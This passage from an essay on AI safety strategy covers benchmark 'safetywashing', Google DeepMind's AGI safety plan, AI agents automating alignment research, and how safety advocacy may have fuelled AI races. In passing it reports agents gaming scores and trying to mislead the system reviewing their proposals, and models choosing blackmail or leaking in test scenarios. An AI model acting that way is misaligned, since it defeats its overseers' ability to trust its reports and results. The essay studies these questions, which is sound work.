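| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 29% |
| TAP | Resists prompts designed to get round its refusals | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
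| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Capability benchmarks have an average correlation of about 68% with one another, so the first three rows look much like further tests of capability. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. A company can improve its results on these just by training a bigger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

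A researcher who spends two years improving a model's score on TruthfulQA may therefore produce a gain that the next, larger model would have shown without her work. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to choose problems that persist or get worse as models grow. Sycophancy and resistance to manipulation look like better choices on these figures.

The developers of the most capable models may also have done the most safety training, which would produce a high correlation even if capability alone achieved nothing. But TruthfulQA scores had a 70% correlation with capability even among base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. More importantly, the study tested benchmarks and not the research behind them. A high correlation on MT-Bench doesn't show that larger models will stop deceiving people, because MT-Bench doesn't test for deception. Ren and colleagues also left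 out areas that lacked established benchmarks, such as research on reading a model's internal workings. Their conclusion that alignment theory is counterproductive goes well beyond what these correlations support.

Later studies have made it harder to give one figure for the link between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how inclined AI agents are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general quality. If that figure is right, quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in safety.

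In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that how closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend on how it is scored. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an AI agent's behaviour are safe. Scores had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge when recognising safe and unsafe records counted equally, but 0.16 when only the safe records counted. On the benchmark's official measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. More knowledgeable models were also somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). With only about 20 models, such correlations can change a lot when a few more are added. An apparent trade-off between two benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, vanished among 18.

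Companies don't always solve safety problems when they have the means. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), where higher scores are safer, Mistral Large scored 0.17 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so size can't explain the difference. Methods for training a model to refuse harmful requests have been public for years, so the gap is probably due in large part to how much each developer wanted to use them.

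### Methods that cost something

Safety methods that make a product worse are a better test of whether research needs persuasion. One is "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a model. It should be safer than training the model to refuse, because a clever prompt can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. But it can also make the model less useful for legitimate work such as developing vaccines, which draws on some of the same biology as making a weapon.

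Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. They write that nobody yet knows how to make unlearning work well, and that it "may impair beneficial use cases too much to be used in practice". There is no finished method for the company to refuse, but even people who want the safety benefit expect that the harm to beneficial uses could rule it out.

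The plan concentrates on misalignment and on misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. It has two lines of defence against misalignment. The company tries to train a model with the intended goals, using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In case that fails, the company also restricts what the model can access and monitors what it does, as it would with an employee who might be a traitor.

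Research alone can't complete most of these steps. The plan doesn't divide them up in this way, but many have a part that managers have to settle:

| Step | What research can provide | What the company still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Tasks that show what a model can do | Which result triggers precautions |
| Limits on access | Ways to vet users and detect misuse | Which customers to turn away |
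| Monitoring | Cheap systems that flag suspicious output | How much to spend on checking it, and when to shut the model down |
| Attempts to break the safeguards | Better methods of attack | Whether the testers are independent, and whether their success delays a release |
| Safer designs | Measurements of what each design costs | How much performance to give up |

The last row covers practical decisions. A model that checks with its user before any irreversible action is safer but slower to work with. If developers let a model explore less during training, it finds fewer ways to cheat but also fewer original solutions. Shah and colleagues want researchers to reduce these losses in speed and originality, but someone must still decide how much of the remaining loss to accept.

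The choices of other companies matter too. If Google DeepMind protects its model against misuse and a rival doesn't, a criminal can use the rival's model. Shah and colleagues describe governance as "equally if not more important" than their technical plan. Nearly all of them worked at Google DeepMind and specialised in technical research, so they had little reason to exaggerate the importance of governance.

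Willing managers would not be enough either. Shah and colleagues hope that researchers will one day understand models' internal workings well enough to detect a model that only pretends to be aligned, but they say this research is still at an early stage.

### Choosing problems that industry neglects

The plan favours methods that fit into current AI development, because Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They consider longer-term work, such as mathematical proofs of safety, worth funding but outside their main approach. This focus may be sensible for a company, but it leaves gaps for others to fill.

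Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should pay close attention to such gaps. One of his examples was research on making AI reliable in situations unlike those it was trained on. He believed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough to sell, so with better reliability research they would release systems sooner, but the systems would be no more reliable at release.

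Christiano answered that companies also care about other qualities, such as speed, and may deploy when the total is good enough. To see how much this matters, suppose reliability and speed both start at zero and each improve by one point a year, and extra research makes reliability improve by 1.5 points a year instead.

- Critch's rule (deploy when reliability reaches 10): deployment moves from year 10 to about year 6.7, and reliability is still 10.
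- Christiano's rule (deploy when reliability and speed add up to 20): deployment moves from year 10 to year 8, and reliability rises from 10 to 12.

Under Christiano's rule, the research makes the deployed system safer but also makes it arrive two years sooner. Critch replied that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that he was comfortable treating it as the only factor. The companies' behaviour in 2026 doesn't fit Christiano's rule neatly, because OpenAI released Astra when its testers could not say whether it was safe.

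Critch thought that even work on aligning one AI system with one user was generally unhelpful for preventing extinction. He expected such research to enable a world where many obedient systems act for different people, too fast for anyone to follow. He estimated that this world posed more risk than individual misaligned systems did. He therefore recommended neglected subjects such as fairness, accountability and computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

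Such research can also make new laws practical. A regulator can hardly require companies to explain an AI system's decisions if nobody knows how to do it. Once researchers have a method, the regulator can make companies use it, whether or not it improves their products. This research relies on governments to create demand, as customers did for RLHF.

One objection is that governments often demand the wrong things, such as rules that protect established companies from competitors. Christiano raised another, that computer scientists may not be the best people to improve institutions. He also defended alignment research, arguing that developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to release one that does something nobody wants.

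Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give Critch some support. They classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered what each company had an incentive to study. They identified three likely gaps: the risks from many AI systems interacting, designs that are safe from the outset, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. The review is two years old, and a subject may be neglected because it is unpromising. But a researcher outside these companies is less likely to duplicate their work if she starts from such a list.

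### When AI does the research

AI systems can now do some alignment research, which may change how much another human researcher adds. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and complying with prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

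For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, saw the scores and started again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores using the geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

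The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times the original size.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

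The test favoured the agents. They tried roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best, while the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. Even if 150 methods were equally good, random variation would make the best one look about 2.6 standard deviations better than average. Anthropic's announcement that its agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20% also inflates the difference, because the 20% is apparently an average over the human ideas. The best of those ideas closed more than half of the gap. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison, and that researchers at frontier developers might have had better ideas.

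The cost comparison is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost up to $960, plus the computing power for training. The human researchers received $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. Another human researcher who proposes and tests training methods may soon add very little for faults that a benchmark already measures well.

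The agents could only do this because they had a benchmark to measure their success. A version of the paper with a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the result more accurately. Somebody has to notice a new fault and build a test for it before agents can work on it, and a bad test will mislead them. An agent told to maximise R-Judge's official score could do quite well by producing a model that labels everything unsafe.

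Chen and colleagues also cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) on the danger that people will miss mistakes in an AI's research when human judgement is the only check. In their own study, they confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods reported in the paper came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

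Automation could make human work on the uncheckable problems more valuable. Suppose a good safety method requires solving both the checkable problems and the uncheckable ones, with chances of 0.5 and 0.2. If AI raises the first chance to 0.9, any given increase in the second adds 1.8 times as much to the overall chance of success as it did before. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study of AI agents doing alignment research, that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If they are right, researchers whose current work is automated will have plenty of harder problems to move to, though they may be less good at solving them.

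Persuasion would also become more valuable, because in the T × A model an increase in adoption is worth more when a method is more likely to exist. The study suggests why adoption would remain a problem. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly reduced a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This is a reasonable way to find methods that companies will use willingly, but it meant the agents could not report a method that made a model much more honest but slightly worse at arithmetic. A manager would have to decide whether the gain in honesty justified the loss.

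### How research persuades people

Muehlhauser valued technical work partly because it attracted able people who ignored arguments about strategy. The history of RLHF supports this view. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in the subtler ways it might fail. Once the method worked, engineers could see those failures in their own models, and even those who would never read an essay about superintelligence may want to know why their chatbot flatters its users.

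Research also turns a worry into a respectable problem that young scientists can define, test and publish results on. All 28 researchers in the comparison with Claude had already written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. In 2013 it would have been hard to find that many people with papers on deception or power seeking by AI. Critch valued research on fairness for a similar reason. He cared more that technical researchers were thinking about fairness at all than whether they had found the best definition of it.

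A demonstration can give managers something definite to act on, as GPT-6.1 Astra's test failures seem to have done at OpenAI. Google DeepMind's plan includes deliberately producing faulty models, partly to gather evidence about how likely such faults are. A sceptical engineer can fairly object that a fault created on purpose may never arise by accident. A fault that appears in the company's own model after normal training is much harder to dismiss.

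The respectability of safety research can also mislead people. Ren and colleagues observe that people tend to accept work as safety research when it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher, even if it mainly makes models more capable. An engineer persuaded by technical research to work on safety could then join such a project and spend years on a problem that her company's product team would have solved anyway.

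## Can persuading developers and armed forces increase the danger?

Persuasion can leave the world worse off, whereas a researcher who solves a problem that a product team would have solved anyway has only wasted her time. In the two-factor model, persuasion loses its whole advantage over research if a quarter of attempts backfire. The early history of the leading AI companies gives some reason to take that possibility seriously.

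### Believing half of a warning

A commenter on *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* argued that warning AI researchers about the danger of their work could lead them to pursue it harder. The commenter was replying to a reader who had called safety promotion a clear winning strategy. AI researchers tend to assume that the system they are building will be both safe and powerful. Anyone warning them has to say that it will be very powerful as well as dangerous, because much of the danger comes from its power. People more easily accept claims that fit what they already think, so the researchers may believe in the power, dismiss the danger and work harder. The commenter thought that if half of them responded like that and the other half became careful, the campaign might do no good overall.

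Persuasion could do more harm than good even when almost every listener responds as hoped, if one listener has far more influence than the others. Suppose 99 out of 100 listeners become a little more careful and each does one unit of good, while the hundredth starts a company that does 100 units of harm. The net effect is one unit of harm.

Safety arguments reached people who started AI companies. Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. The funder was the investor Peter Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and influenced Thiel's early investments in AI. But Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, so his early enthusiasm, rather than his later fear, may have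 influenced some of these people.

The evidence about OpenAI is more direct, because one of its founders has testified under oath. Fortune (2026) recounts that Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded it in 2015 after weeks of discussing their fears about AI. Musk told a court in April 2026 that he had once asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. By Musk's account, Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for minding. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as saying that OpenAI exists because of that insult. He wanted the opposite of Google, and took that to mean an open-source non-profit.

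Fear of AI was clearly among the motives of OpenAI's founders. Musk described the founding as an act of conscience, which suited his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer gave the jury a different picture. But evidence filed before the trial showed Musk and Altman agreeing in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman, on the other side of the case, has also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, though he may have enjoyed crediting one of his fiercest critics.

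Anthropic followed in 2021, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after disputes about safety and how Altman ran the company. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both major donors to AI safety work. Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind.

Musk and Amodei made a different mistake from the one the 2012 commenter had predicted. They believed in the danger, and concluded that somebody less careful would build AI if they did not. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Fully convincing an ambitious listener of the danger can therefore still add a competitor to the race.

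The same reasoning affected decisions inside OpenAI. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of the company, recounts that Amodei argued for making its language models bigger as fast as possible and delaying their release, so that OpenAI would have time to make them safe. His team trained GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type. OpenAI began offering it to outside developers in June 2020. Researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta then pressed their managers for the resources to build similar models, and OpenAI began to lose the time Amodei had hoped to gain.

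### Would the companies have existed anyway?

Fortune (2025) reports that Altman told an interviewer it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him about starting an AGI project. If so few people wanted to build AGI, a warning that led even a few rich or gifted people to join the effort could have made a large difference.

Hao concludes that neither Google nor the Chinese companies put unlimited money into large language models until ChatGPT had succeeded. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design these models depend on. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had asked his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but executives did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. On this evidence, the warnings may have brought frontier AI forward by years, though nobody can know when it would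 have arrived without them.

An earlier start may also have made progress more gradual. Chips would have kept improving even if nobody had tried to build AGI, so a developer starting later could have moved from weak systems to very strong ones in a short time. Christiano thinks this effect was real and guesses that it did more good than all the extra safety research slower progress would have allowed. He worked on OpenAI's early models, so he has a reason to see their effects favourably. Critics answer that AI companies' orders for chips led manufacturers to produce more of them, in which case the early start created some of the computing power it was supposed to use up.

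The warnings also affected who is in charge. Without them, the leading developers might all have had leaders who shared Page's indifference. In July 2026, more than a thousand AI employees asked in a letter for a way to pace AI, and a workforce that had never heard the arguments would be very unlikely to have written it. We can be fairly confident that safety arguments changed who founded the leading companies, but the evidence that those arguments made the outcome worse is much weaker.

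Warnings about AI are most likely to bring in new developers when advocates tell rich or ambitious outsiders that AI will transform the world but don't ask them for anything specific. Introducing a founder to an investor is even riskier. Asking a Google engineer for one more test carries little of this risk, since the engineer already knows how powerful the model is. General warnings probably also advertise AI less than they did in 2012, because ChatGPT has since made its power widely known. Technical research can speed up AI too, as RLHF did, but it usually does so by improving a product that somebody is already building, whereas a warning can bring in a new developer.

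### Lending skill and a good name

Concerned people can help a company race even if they never start one. Remmelt Ellen, who wrote *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, believes that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good on average. He gives four reasons:

- The work can't catch up. Engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, and general methods for containing them won't keep pace.
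- It helps to make AI more capable. Techniques for inspecting and aligning a model also help to turn it into a product, and a paper about a dangerous capability may inspire someone to build it.
- Competition changes the company. Anthropic, for example, told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable.
- It makes the company look responsible, which helps with recruitment, lobbying and sales.

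If the first reason is right, it counts against nearly all research on containing advanced AI, wherever people do it. The second reason also applies to academics who publish their work. Only the last two are specific to working for an AI company, so they matter most for safety promotion.

Ellen extends the last point to the people who recommend these jobs. He complained that 80,000 Hours' job board described openings as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems when some were in product engineering or IT support. A reader asked whether the organisation was lending its good reputation to the companies. 80,000 Hours took down one listing Ellen had flagged, but told him working at an AI company, even in a non-safety role, could be the best step for some readers.

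A reputation for caution seems to attract talent. White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes a commentator who thinks OpenAI lost its lead partly because so many of its people moved to Anthropic. The commentator says they moved because Anthropic lets researchers build something like a god while seeing themselves as people who care about the dangers. This is one observer's opinion, given without figures, but it fits Amodei's remark that candidates choose Anthropic for its responsible practices.

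Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of a company's 2,000 engineers joined because of its reputation for safety, and each is 10% more productive than the person the company would otherwise have hired. Together they add the work of 30 engineers, or 1.5%. If progress is proportional to the work done, the company gains about five days of progress a year. One ordinary recruit's share of that is tiny, and a single good safety decision could outweigh it. This estimate doesn't apply to people like Amodei, who would have been much harder to replace.

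One of Ellen's readers defended joining AI companies by arguing that people in an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs. In this reader's view, the organisation will come to believe that AI could kill everyone if worried employees keep arguing it persuasively, but if worried people stay away, the company will hire people who don't worry. The reader even recommended jobs that make AI more capable, because colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist's fears more easily than an ordinary engineer's.

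Ellen replied that the decision shouldn't be treated as an individual one. He argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending the companies, a whole community would see that it might have to restrict those companies. He would rather the companies hired less talented people with a worse image. His argument is stronger for 80,000 Hours, which advises thousands of readers, than for one engineer, whose refusal nobody would notice. The reader's argument also depends on many people joining, since a single worried engineer won't change what 2,000 colleagues believe.

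The best argument for working for an AI company and lending it credibility is that careful developers at the frontier can set standards for the others. Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He thinks frontier developers are unusually well placed to demonstrate good ways of testing for danger, share credible evidence of it, and support regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does good overall. He adds that a person can do good while working for an institution that does harm.

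Anthropic's record supports his point about evidence better than his point about standards. It disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, which a more secretive developer might have hidden. Rivals may have copied its safety framework, but Anthropic has since dropped the promise to pause that made the framework demanding.

Ellen's objection applies most strongly to engineers who take product jobs and advisers who publicly recommend the company. An outside evaluator who publishes bad results as readily as good ones gives the company much less support, although its managers can still advertise a test that the model passed. Someone who helps a defence ministry write a test into its contracts gives the developer hardly any support.

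### When the job changes the persuader

Before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith published an account of how the job might distort his judgement. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He showed the text to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. He needs the company's approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

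Carlsmith doesn't expect the formal rules to be the main difficulty. He mentions informal pressure, confidential information, lack of time and, like 80,000 Hours, the influence of like-minded colleagues. Owning shares could also make him reluctant to push for anything that hurts the company commercially. His precautions resemble those that 80,000 Hours recommends, but he had only planned them and had not yet started the job. Comparing his writing after several years there with his earlier writing would be a better test.

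He also refuses to promise that his views will never move closer to his colleagues'. An employee may become less worried for a good reason, such as seeing reassuring evidence. To tell whether the evidence or her ties to the company changed her mind, we could ask whether the same evidence reassures people who own no shares and have no friends there. Confidentiality often makes that impossible to check.

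Employees who try to persuade a company gain influence as they become more senior, so even a slow drift towards the company's view can matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in seven concerned employees adopts the company's view each year. After five years only 46% are still concerned, and by then they and the employees who changed their minds are equally senior. Some people do resist, such as Jacob Coxon and Jeffrey Ladish, who both left Anthropic and criticised the industry in public. Outsiders hear from people like them but rarely from employees who quietly stopped raising objections.

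A company can also lose its internal critics without changing anyone's mind. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left after a dispute with Google over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Either way, the remaining staff learned that they could lose their jobs for writing such a paper.

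In the discussion of Ellen's essay, one reader argued that nobody had blown the whistle because current systems couldn't yet threaten humanity, and that whistleblowers would come forward once a company had developed AGI internally. Ellen wanted them to act much earlier and report present harms, such as illegal use of data, because the companies would be too powerful by then. The possibility of capture strengthens Ellen's case, since waiting gives an employer more time to change an employee's idea of what is worth reporting.

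Outsiders can come under similar pressure. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic depend on those companies for access, so they may soften a report to avoid losing it. An adviser to generals may likewise avoid saying anything that could lose him his clearance. An employee with valuable shares probably faces the most pressure. A researcher like Vael Gates, who talks to an engineer only once, has almost nothing to lose by being frank.

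### Persuading an armed force that AI will decide wars

In 2013 Yudkowsky used Leo Szilard as an example of a scientist who had persuaded a government. Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years because he feared what people would do with it. But in 1939, just after German scientists had split the uranium atom, he believed that Hitler might get a bomb first, so he arranged for Einstein's letter to Roosevelt.

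Szilard was wrong about the race. In June 1942 German leaders decided against an all-out effort, because they were short of materials and a bomb would take too long to affect the war. The American project continued, and in its peak year cost 0.4% of national income. By late 1944 it was clear to the Allies that Germany had given up. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, then left because the reason for his work had gone, and he was the only scientist to do so. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been offered terms and refused them. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, and the Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested its own bomb four years later.

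Officials acted on Szilard's advice when he urged them to move faster but ignored it when he urged restraint. By 1945 the Manhattan Project had its own leaders and budget and could continue without him. Someone who convinces a defence department that AI is militarily decisive may likewise be unable to persuade it to hold back later.

The comparison with Szilard is limited because he asked for a bomb, whereas someone promoting AI safety asks for care. His famous letter also had less effect than people may assume. It led at first to a committee with a few thousand dollars to spend, and Roosevelt approved a serious programme only in October 1941, after British scientists had reported that a bomb was feasible. Szilard's decision was also reasonable given what he knew in 1939, and the clearer mistake was continuing the work after the German threat had disappeared.

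American experts misjudged another race in the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had read secret estimates that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. He and his colleagues worked seventy-hour weeks because they believed they were preventing a nuclear war. Ellsberg's sincerity made him more persuasive, and the group's warnings helped to justify a rapid American build-up. The estimates were far too high. By 1961 intelligence had found only four such Soviet missiles, while the United States had about forty.

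### Is an AI arms race already under way?

American armed forces already consider AI important. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for the Department of War describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future" under the heading "Speed Wins". Officials must rank AI projects by speed and impact every month, and military exercises without meaningful use of AI face a funding review. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls success "not optional". A U.S. Navy official said that the Navy's AI strategy formalised a direction the service had already taken.

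None of this shows that safety advocates started the race. Hegseth attributed it to the pace of commercial innovation and to America's adversaries, and he didn't mention extinction. The advocates may have contributed indirectly, because some of that commercial innovation came from companies whose founders had listened to them.

The Pentagon has adopted the word "superintelligence", which advocates also use and which is the title of Bostrom's book. In November 2026 the Pentagon's AI office became the Superintelligence Office, with the same mission as before, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. Its head spoke of using "sovereign superintelligence" to ensure military superiority. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Trump said the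 name was changed because "artificial" made the technology sound unreal, so the new name probably owes little to Bostrom. But when a persuader warns an official about superintelligence, the official may now think the word refers to a programme he is supposed to expand.

The rival is more real than it was in 1942. *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, from the Syrian state news agency SANA, summarises a November report by the commission that advises the US Congress on China. The commission found that China's army had used AI in exercises this year to recognise targets and allocate fire, and that it was trying to buy advanced American chips. It also found that China still couldn't make the most advanced processors and memory itself. This is good evidence of competition over drones and targeting, but it doesn't show that China is racing to build AGI. An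 official who confuses the two could repeat the missile-gap mistake.

Even a real race may not be worth joining. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, worldspiritsockpuppet imagines rival cities racing to haul wooden horses through their own gates, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city isn't wise to haul in a horse just because other cities are doing so. A persuader could use this argument with officers who accept that China is competing, because they would only have to doubt whether an AI system would stay loyal to its owner, which they already worry about.

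Warning that a model is dangerous because it can break into computers can also make armed forces want it as a weapon. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the Pentagon's ban, and was testing whether it could hack into highly protected foreign networks. The agency's officials also argued that they needed Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. A warning may have made little difference in this case, because the agency employs many expert hackers and would surely have noticed the model's abilities anyway.

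Apart from the risk that AI companies' loose vocabulary will lower military standards, approaching armed forces is dangerous mainly because of what the persuader says about power. Telling a general that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world gives him a reason to hurry, even if he also hears about safety. Briefings that exaggerate a rival's progress to get attention are also high-risk. If he is instead shown that a model exceeded its orders in 3 trials out of 100, he has a reason to delay that model and learns little about who is ahead. Requests for tests, access limits or an off switch carry a similarly low risk.

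Experts who understand a weapon can also help governments to limit it. In 1960 and 1961, while the United States was still building up its forces in response to a supposed missile gap, Thomas Schelling and others worked out much of the theory of arms control. Several members of their circle later joined the government, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit nuclear arms. The theorists could offer officials ideas for limiting weapons as well as a warning about them, but the agreement still came more than a decade after the build-up began.
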